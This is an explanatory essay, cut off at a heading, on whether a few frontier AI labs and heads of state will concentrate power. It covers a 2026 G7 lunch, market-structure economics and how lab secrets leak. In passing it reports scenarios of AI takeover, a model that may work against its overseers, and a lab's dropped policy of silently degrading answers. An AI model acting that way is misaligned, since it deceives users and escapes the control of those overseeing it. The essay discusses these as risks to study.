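# Concentration of power among frontier AI labs and heads of state

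## The picture of a few labs and heads of state, and what it claims

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Some researchers and forecasters expect a few of these labs, along with a few presidents, prime ministers and party leaders, to end up deciding major questions about war, work and government that far more people have a say in today. They usually call this worry "AI-driven power concentration". It rests partly on what anyone can already observe, such as how few companies train the best models, but much of it rests on forecasts about AI systems that do not exist yet. People who agree about the observations can disagree sharply about the forecasts.

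### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, the leaders of the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy held a working lunch with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and around ten other technology executives. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that AI chiefs had never before joined a working session of G7 leaders.

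The seating attracted as much comment as the talk. President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Emmanuel Macron, the host, sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Altman also met one-to-one with many of the heads of state, who repeatedly told him they wanted the AI companies as dependable partners. Axios' *New global order* reported all this and concluded that the companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states."

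The guest list was broader than the photographs suggest. Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. At least one AI company from every G7 country attended. Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) lists Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. India's Sarvam AI sent someone too. Bitter reads the list as a sign that the other G7 members do not want to depend on the United States.

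They had a fresh reason, because five days earlier the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by taking both models offline worldwide. American allies now knew that Washington could cut them off "at a moment's notice", as Euronews (2026) put it, so much of the diplomacy concerned a way around the ban. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies outside the United States could use the restricted models.

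The executives also made requests. Quartz (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Amodei wanted the allies to restrict chip sales to China together and adopt common rules for who may use the strongest models. Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body. Altman proposed an international forum that would set testing standards, and told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that creating such standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Axios's *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. The press could not attend, and other companies did not immediately answer Axios's questions, so the coverage relies disproportionately on OpenAI's account of the lunch.

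The G7 leaders decided very little about frontier AI at Évian. They adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals, but none is about frontier AI. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) counts 182 commitments in them. Frontier AI gets one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which asks finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The G7 call on children's safety online refers to common standards for assessing AI models' effects on minors, which Bitter describes more broadly as a unanimous agreement on common standards for assessing AI models.

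Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, announced a plan for democracies to build a platform for setting common standards on frontier models, and for ministers to meet in September to finish the work. Before the summit, Lehane had expected the companies to leave with a package of voluntary commitments, according to Quartz, which concluded afterwards that nothing concrete had emerged. China, the other major AI power, had no seat at the summit, and its foreign minister called the same day for a global AI organisation open to every country.

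The lunch is decent evidence that governments and labs want something from each other, but weak evidence that the labs now rule alongside governments. The most important AI decision that week was the American order of 12 June, and the company that received it obeyed it despite disagreeing.

### Five claims

"A few labs and a few leaders will run everything" is too loose to test. It holds at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

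1. **Few labs can reach the frontier.** Training the best models takes so much money, so many chips and such scarce staff that only a handful of companies can do it.
2. **Those labs know things others do not.** Their staff understand how to build the models, and see what a new model can do while the company is still using it only internally.
3. **Governments and labs come to depend on each other.** States want the models for defence, intelligence and growth. Labs want permits, power, contracts and protection.
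4. **AI replaces the people whose cooperation power now requires.** Soldiers, officials and employees can refuse an order or drag their feet. Software that does their jobs might not.
5. **Existing checks fail to adapt.** A check here means any person or body able to refuse, delay, expose or reverse a decision: a court, a parliament, a company board, a rival firm, a newspaper.

The second and third claims are often made together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that the frontier labs hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses. This makes the labs indispensable to states and powerful in their own right. The heads of state who lined up to see Altman at Évian seem to have reasoned the same way.

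If the first three claims are all true, the result is a small, well-informed industry with close ties to government, and such industries have existed before. Few companies can build a fighter jet, for example. These companies know things their customers do not, and their governments could not easily replace them. But Congress can still cancel the programme, a court can still hear a case against the manufacturer, and the jet does nothing until a pilot agrees to fly it. The companies have influence, sometimes a great deal of it, but they can still be checked. For labs and heads of state to be beyond check, AI would also have to replace the people who can refuse to cooperate, as the pilot can, and checks such as Congress and the courts would have to fail.

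AI could also replace people without the rest of the picture coming true. A president who wants to get rid of reluctant officials needs only one willing supplier, however large the AI industry is, or possibly just an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Showing that there will be thirty frontier labs instead of five would therefore address only part of the worry. The Évian lunch has no bearing on the claim about replacing people, since no one was replaced there.

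### What power is, and who would hold it

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes, including against the will of others. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use nearly the same definition, which they take from the sociologist Max Weber. Power concentrates when fewer people can decide large matters and fewer can stop them. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration much more strictly, with three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that gets a tax break from a finance minister has power under the general definition but falls far short of the extreme one.

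Power also comes in kinds. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The sources of social power*, a history whose first volume appeared in 1986, distinguishes four sources:

- *Ideological* power comes from organising knowledge and meaning, which people need in order to make sense of their lives. Churches are the classic holders. A company that decides how a popular chatbot answers questions has some of it.
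- *Economic* power comes from organising how people produce, distribute and consume what they live on.
- *Military* power is the mobilisation of violence, "the bluntest form of power" according to *Sources of power*, a summary of Mann's model hosted by the University of Sussex.
- *Political* power comes from regulating a territory from a centre, which is to say from running a state.

Holders of one kind of power can convert it into another. Who Rules America, a website about power in the United States, notes that economic power can become political power and that military power can conquer political power. A frontier lab starts with a lot of economic power and growing ideological power, but no army or territory. For its power to go unchecked, it would have to use what it has to capture a state or to build something that makes the state's army irrelevant. A head of state starts with soldiers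 and laws but doesn't know how to build the models. A partnership between them worries people more than either does alone because each has what the other lacks.

That leaves four places where power could pile up.

Power could concentrate in a single firm. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates the danger with a fictional company, Apex AI, in 2029. A related 80,000 Hours podcast episode describes a version in which one company's executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. The host admits that such stories can feel "a bit sci-fi" and asks whether checks and balances would simply prevent them. The question is fair, and only the fifth of the five claims answers it.

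Power could be concentrated in several firms, none dominant, that jointly set terms for everyone else. Altman said at Évian that "No single lab should be making the decisions," which rejects control by one company but leaves open control by a group of them. A standards body that the leading labs designed for themselves would be a mild version of this. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) urges G7 leaders to include government and civil society in setting standards.

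Power could be concentrated in one government. The June order is a small example, in which officials in Washington decided who in the world could use two products, and prime ministers elsewhere found out afterwards.

A firm and a government could also act together. Each would then lose its best-placed critic, because the government would stop policing the firm and the firm would no longer be a supplier that might refuse the government.

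These cases need different remedies, and some of the remedies conflict. For example, putting a lab under state control ends the power of its executives but gives their models to a president who already commands the army and the tax office.

### Where the picture comes from

The suspicion that a small, overlapping group runs things is older than AI. In 1956 the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* that people at the top of American corporations, the military and politics made the important decisions. Austin Sarat, who teaches jurisprudence and political science at Amherst College, applied the phrase to Évian in The Fulcrum's *AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World’s New “Power Elite”* (2026). He pointed out that the largest energy companies, media conglomerates and militaries had nobody at the lunch. The comparison fits AI executives' access but not the fourth claim,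 because Mills's generals and chairmen could do nothing without the many people in their organisations.

Writers on AI added the idea that AI progress could speed itself up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now usually means a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond it. Both matter here because a feedback loop with a fast takeoff could widen one developer's lead over the next. If a lab is six months ahead and its AI makes research go ten times faster during those six months, the lab makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace before its rival reaches the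 same starting point.

The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead is large enough to let it dominate the world completely. If it uses that advantage, the outcome may be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project alone in the lead, while a takeoff lasting decades would probably leave several. He treated governments mainly as outsiders that might take over a project, and expected them to try to nationalise any project on their soil that seemed close to takeoff.

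Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the state the central role. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would draw the leading labs into a national effort, which he called "the Project", with the companies acting somewhat like defence contractors. His main reasons were that start-ups could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies and that a private chief executive should not command what amounts to a superweapon. He was fairly relaxed about the president commanding it because he trusted the American constitution and the military chain of command to hold, so he accepted most of the picture but rejected the claim that checks fail.

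AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the version closest to the scene at Évian. A fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose data centres have already cost $100 billion, automates its own research and pulls ahead. The government leaves it in private hands, but officials and company executives form a small oversight committee, which has to decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against them. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee races on and the AI eventually takes over. In the other, the committee slows down and ends up controlling superintelligent AI, and AI 2027 discusses whether its members would use that control to keep power permanently.

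## Why the cost of training leaves few frontier labs

The claim that only a handful of companies can reach the frontier depends less on forecasts than the other four claims do. A frontier lab spends heavily before it has anything to sell, and economists have long studied industries with such upfront costs. Their models give a rough idea of how many firms can survive and help explain why a booming market might not support more.

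### What a lab pays for, and when

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a lab's costs into three parts. Pre-training, which produces the general model, costs a great deal and happens once per model. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use such as medical records, costs much less and happens once for each such use. Inference, which is running the model for customers, costs a little for each request. The cost of pre-training is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion.

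Pre-training costs have risen fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. They also cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. If that pace continued after 2023, a single training run would cost about $4 billion in 2026 and would pass $1 trillion around 2031. The pace can't last, because no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever. However, estimates like these usually count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

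Staff and data add to the cost. Researchers like to work with other good researchers and plenty of compute, so a newcomer usually has to pay more to hire them away from the leading labs. Companies that own a search engine or a social network have text and video that others can't easily get.

Serving customers costs less than training models, but it is still expensive. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. That looks too low, because it implies that serving customers alone cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute that quarter and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, so all its compute, including research, cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue.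 By either estimate, an extra customer costs an AI lab much more than an extra copy of a spreadsheet program costs a software company.

### How many firms a market can hold

In this model, S is the total that customers spend and F is the up-front cost of being in the business. The model assumes "unit-elastic" demand, meaning that customers spend the same total whatever the price, so if the price halves they buy twice as much. It also assumes Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price then settles at the level where customers buy all of the firms' output.

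*The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) sets out how prices and earnings depend on the number of firms. If N identical firms each have a running cost of c per unit, the price is c × N/(N − 1). Two firms charge double their running cost, five charge 25% more than it, and ten charge about 11% more. If customers spend S in total, each firm's revenue is S/N. Running costs take all but 1/N of that revenue, so each firm earns S/N² towards its up-front cost. These earnings fall with the square of N because extra firms both split the customers and push down the price.

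Firms keep entering as long as S/N² covers F. Entry therefore stops at N = √(S/F).

| Market size S | Up-front cost F | Firms that survive, √(S/F) | Price above running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 11% |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 25% |

With S = 100 and F = 4, a sixth firm would leave every firm with 100/36, or about 2.8, which doesn't cover the 4 each has spent. Quadrupling the market only doubles the number of firms, from five to ten. If the up-front cost quadruples too, the number stays at five.

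The result also depends on how firms compete, and tougher price competition leaves room for fewer of them. In Bertrand competition, firms with identical products undercut each other until the price equals the running cost. No firm then earns anything towards F, so only one can survive. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI industry was close to this case in late 2024, when observers believed that the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. The price war was therefore a reason to expect some of the labs to drop out, even though it made the industry look healthy.

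### When firms choose their own costs

In the table, F is taken as given, like the cost of building the smallest efficient factory. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton asked what happens when firms set F themselves, by spending on advertising or research to make customers prefer their product. A cost is "sunk" if a firm can't recover it by leaving the market, and "endogenous" if competition determines its size. In a bigger market a better product wins more revenue, so each firm spends more on quality and F rises with S, as in the bottom row of the table.

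Sutton tested the theory in six countries on twenty food and drink markets, where the spending is mostly on advertising. Concentration among supermarkets similarly stays well above zero however large the market becomes.

Sheldon writes the cost of reaching quality u as F(u) = F₀ + (a/γ)(u^γ − 1), where F₀ is the unavoidable cost of entry, a is the price of a unit of research, and γ measures how quickly the returns to research diminish. Doubling an already high quality multiplies the cost by about four when γ is 2 and by about 64 when γ is 6.

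Sheldon's equations imply that as the market grows without limit, the number of firms, N, approaches the solution to N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2, which doesn't depend on market size, S. A higher γ means that research spending runs into diminishing returns more quickly. N settles at about 2.6 if γ is 2, 4.8 if γ is 6, and 6.9 if γ is 10. More firms survive when returns diminish faster because no firm can buy a decisive lead.

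γ is hard to know for AI. Labs use "scaling laws" to predict how much better a model gets with more compute, but γ depends on how much more customers will pay for the improvement. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes might be worth slightly more to a student and far more to a company that wants to run it overnight unsupervised.

The number of firms can even fall as a market grows. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) simulates a market in which firms start spending on quality once it reaches a size of 1,000, when it has room for about three of them. Beyond that size, the number of firms slowly falls and the price rises. Customers are still better off, because quality rises faster than the price. Concentration that benefits customers in this way is awkward for competition authorities, who normally look for overcharging.

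An industry can spend heavily on research and still have many firms. In a later version of Sutton's theory, which Sheldon also describes, this can happen when firms follow separate lines of research and progress in one line doesn't take customers from the others. A better heart drug, for example, takes no patients from a company that makes antibiotics.

Sheldon suggests that the genetically modified crop industry became concentrated. In the 1980s, many small start-ups did the basic research. In the 1990s, a company that wanted to tailor a crop needed useful genes, the methods for inserting them and top seed lines all at once, which raised costs. The big life-science firms bought the start-ups, and from 1998 six firms accounted for over 80% of the trials of such crops for release in the United States. Sheldon calls this fit between theory and history plausible but did not test it statistically.

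### Whether AI fits

AI looks more like the crops than the drugs. One general model can write code, plan a holiday and check a contract, so a lab that improves its general model becomes a stronger competitor in all those markets at once. Exceptions, such as small models designed to run on phones, don't compete for the frontier.

Korinek and Vipra conclude that rising investment is quickly reducing the number of labs that a market of a given size can support. The market is growing too, and they say it is unclear whether it or investment will grow faster. They think this pressure helps explain some odd deals in 2024, when large companies took on the founders and staff of struggling start-ups without formally buying them. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

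Two years later, Anthropic's accounts allow a partial test. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was only 4.3 times as high. If the whole industry had grown that way, and if that spending stood for F, then S/F would have tripled and there would be room for about 1.7 times as many firms. Sutton's argument implies little or no extra room.

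I wouldn't put much weight on this, because one company's revenue doesn't represent the whole market and much of the spending is on serving customers. The pattern also reversed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 47% but spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 75%. Anthropic attributed the resulting fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

Anthropic's commitments are stronger evidence to the contrary. *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (Euronews, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 the company disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing. According to Sacra's breakdown, about half of that falls before 2031 and nearly all the rest before 2045. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total within twelve months of 30 September, when it had about $147 billion in cash, investments and available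 credit.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes with conditions or rights to terminate. The total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Readers of the company's original October prospectus arrived at different totals. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion.

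Much of the $895 billion will pay for serving customers, which the simple model treats as a running cost, so the total isn't the price of becoming a frontier lab. Anthropic has turned part of that running cost into a fixed one by signing contracts that last up to twenty years. But a company with too many data centres might be able to sublet some, whereas it can't recover the cost of a failed training run.

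Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On balance, it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, because customers were paying for most of the rest. That is less than the commitments suggest, but it understates the cost of entry, because a newcomer would have to match established labs without any revenue from customers.

Anthropic's core business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, is to have AI improve its own research, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If the other labs believe the same about themselves, each has a reason to keep up with the others' spending even when better models bring in little extra revenue.

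### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated above 1,800.

Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. The squares of those three shares alone add up to 2,470 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, so the two should arguably count as one supplier with 69%, which raises the score to at least 4,810. But this market was only about $3 billion, less than Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and the shares don't show who leads today.

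The index is still useful without current shares, because the number of firms sets a minimum score. The minimum is 3,333 for three firms, 2,000 for five and 1,667 for six. An industry with three to five labs is therefore highly concentrated by the American standard whatever their market shares, and one with six is close to that threshold even if all six are the same size.

### The suppliers behind the labs

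The labs depend on an even smaller number of suppliers. Korinek and Vipra describe a chip industry in which several companies each have a near-monopoly on one stage of production. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and one estimate from early 2024 put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at 98%. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips and relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

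Nvidia has since become easier to work around. Forlini reports that Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google, using software it spent years building. This gives Anthropic some bargaining power over chip designers, but much less over TSMC, which makes advanced chips for all four. Designing a new chip takes a good team and a lot of money, but building a rival to TSMC or ASML would take much longer.

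Among their suppliers, labs deal most directly with cloud companies, which rent out computing power. According to Forlini, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its plans from what it orders. Its hosting agreement with Google alone is worth at least $121.3 billion, according to Sacra. OpenAI has depended even more heavily on one supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors, cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, and that close to half of the spending went to Microsoft.

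Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors by leasing its own data centres through other partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. But Google and Amazon are among the companies that may help finance its infrastructure, behind the chip company Broadcom.

A list of labs overstates how many independent companies there are. Google owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic, and it rents Anthropic the chips it runs on. If Google and Anthropic disagreed about something important, Google would have more leverage than an ordinary rival. In 2024 the American, British and European competition authorities issued a joint statement raising similar concerns about control of key inputs and partnerships between firms.

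The same dependence can also limit the labs' power, since a supplier can refuse to serve them. But the suppliers are a few very large companies with billions of dollars at stake in the labs' success.

### Cheaper models and new rivals

Reaching the frontier costs more than it used to, even though matching any fixed level of capability has become cheaper. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. Korinek and Vipra count 16 labs that had models better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92%. A country or company satisfied with last year's best model has many more suppliers to choose from than one that needs this year's.

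The leading models also performed similarly. In blind comparisons by users in late 2024, OpenAI's best model beat Google's about 55% of the time and the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, about 58%. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market, but few people can spend as much as Musk. By 2026 another Musk company, SpaceX, had agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion worth of compute to Anthropic, so a company can now make money from its data centres even when they run a competitor's models.

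Competition between frontier labs remained strong in 2026. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI when Anthropic launched a legal product.

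Chinese labs add to the pressure. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that American cloud companies now rent out. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its own model on an earlier Kimi model. A company like Cursor can now get a capable model without paying for pre-training if it accepts being somewhat behind the frontier.

Cheap older models do a lot to spread the use of AI, but much less to spread control of the frontier, because some customers will pay more for a better model. Anthropic charges $10 for a million tokens (short chunks of text) written by its Sonnet 5.5 model and $50 for the same amount from the more capable Fable 5.1. Part of that gap presumably reflects higher running costs, but Fable's customers could have used Sonnet for a fifth of the price, so they must think the extra quality is worth a lot. That willingness to pay keeps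 F rising in Sutton's model.

### Whether a few fierce rivals hold concentrated power

Having few labs doesn't by itself give any one of them much power over its customers. In the simple model, five labs that compete for every contract can charge only 25% more than their running costs. A customer that dislikes one lab's terms, even a government, can try another's.

Competition is much less help when all the labs want to do the same thing. Each might prefer to test its models for longer, for example, but worry that a rival would release first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 on how severe 24 kinds of harm from AI were likely to be over the next five years. The experts put the race between developers and the centralisation of power in their top five. On average, they gave the race a 16.6% chance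 of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. These numbers are opinions with no track record behind them. Still, if the experts are right, adding more rivals could make power less centralised but worsen the race.

Labs can also act together more easily when there are few of them. A handful of chief executives can agree in one meeting on a testing standard, which might be good, or on what to ask of a president. An industry of 500 firms would need a trade association, and its discussions would probably leak. So I think three to six labs hold concentrated power over which models get built and how carefully, even though none of them has much power over its customers.

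That could change if one lab pulled away from the rest. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies entered and lost money for years before one or two won. AI lacks one of the main causes of that outcome, because a person gains little from other people using the same chatbot. But AI can speed up AI research, which leads to better AI, and the platforms had no such feedback loop. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, this loop could let one lab dominate the market.

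## How labs keep knowledge secret, and how it leaks

A lab that pulls ahead keeps its lead only as long as its rivals can't copy what it did. The second of the five claims, that frontier labs know things others don't, is therefore partly about how long their secrets last, since a secret kept for four months gives a lab much less power than one kept for four years.

### Three kinds of secret

Labs keep back their methods for training models, some of the models themselves, and some of the discoveries they make with those models.

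AI labs used to publish their training methods. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed the sources of its training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the size, data, hardware and training method, and the company gave both competition and safety as reasons. Developers of open-weight models also withhold information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without that information, outsiders can run the models but can't repeat the training.

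Labs also use models that the public can't. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model on 15 July 2026 was "Model 2", which it used only internally. Anthropic rated it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, according to Retraction Watch. Mathematicians could read the proofs but couldn't try the model on their own problems.

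Labs give some models to a few outsiders first. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts Anthropic's report that a preview of Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Under Project Glasswing, begun in spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. This was probably sensible, but it let a private company choose who could defend themselves first.

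A lab can keep a discovery secret, such as the flaws that Mythos found, even after releasing the model that made it. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had restricted access to their recent findings of weaknesses in cryptography. The US National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to pause this research.

Some secrets stay valuable longer than others. A software flaw is nearly worthless to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix, and an unreleased model loses most of its value when a better one arrives. A good training method can stay useful for years if rivals don't find it.

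### Using a model before outsiders know it exists

Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model that it hasn't released. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explained why it matters in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A lab can put a new model to work, most obviously on AI research, well before releasing it. Outsiders learn what AI can do mainly from releases, so a lab could build a successor or two with the model's help before anyone else knew the first model existed. Stix and colleagues worried that a company could gather enough power this way to threaten democratic institutions, without anybody noticing in time to object.

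In 2025 this was mostly a forecast. There is now some evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

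The estimate is imprecise, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capability have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR thinks that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

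Google, Meta and OpenAI also use AI agents this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents working inside those three companies as well as Anthropic.

Anthropic reviews a model before deploying it internally and monitors what it does afterward. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that one of the company's two safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable when the technology changes every few months, but it leaves the company to judge its own most consequential use of AI.

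### How secrets get out

Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A researcher who leaves can't legally take files, but she will remember which of ten approaches worked, and that alone could save her new employer from paying to try the nine that failed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes relatively few people as able to meaningfully advance the frontier, so a single departure can matter.

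People can carry knowledge into labs as well as out of them. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah wrote to Britain's AI minister about Matt Clifford. He chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, and intended to stay on as chair while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah asked what would prevent him from sharing, even by accident, commercially valuable information he got through ARIA.

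Labs also read what their rivals publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says this is the main way competitors learn about each other's work, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Cotra, who has investigated AI companies for METR, often talks to researchers who study other labs' papers and risk reports for ideas on training and monitoring. She thinks these documents usually lack the detail needed to be really useful. But rivals can learn even from a vague paper that an approach worked.

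A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its makers trained it. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which researchers call distillation. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese lab DeepSeek doing this. According to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay on Andy Konwinski's website, Anthropic adopted a policy under which it could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, then dropped it after researchers objected. Distillation doesn't work on a model that the lab keeps to itself, so a lab that wants to protect a lead has a reason to release its models late, or only to customers it trusts.

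Unreleased models can still be stolen. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models, the numbers that training produces, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, but a thief could run the finished model on a small cluster. Secrets about infrastructure are also worth stealing. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies.

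AI is reducing the human work needed to attempt this sort of theft. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, including technology firms. The agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, although only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. But stolen weights go out of date, and a thief doesn't learn from them how to train the next model.

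A rival can also work out the secret for itself. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If so, a model that cost $1 billion to train today would cost between $17 million and $330 million to match a year from now. Security at the first lab would not prevent this, though secrecy might slow it down, since some of that progress comes from labs learning from one another.

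DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to tell these leaks apart. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later and published a paper describing its training. By then DeepSeek knew that someone had made the idea work, but it may have found the method independently, learned something from OpenAI's outputs, or both.

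Plugging one leak helps less than a lab might hope. If each of these five leaks would take 20 months on average to give a secret away, and they happen at random and independently, the secret lasts four months on average, because any of the five could reveal it first. Stopping one of them completely would add only one month. If rediscovery instead takes 6 months on average and each of the other four takes 24, the secret lasts three months on average, and perfect protection against staff moves, papers, distillation and theft would only extend that to six. Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely differ from one secret to another.

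Knowledge of a software flaw can leak when developers publish a fix, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

### How far behind the followers are

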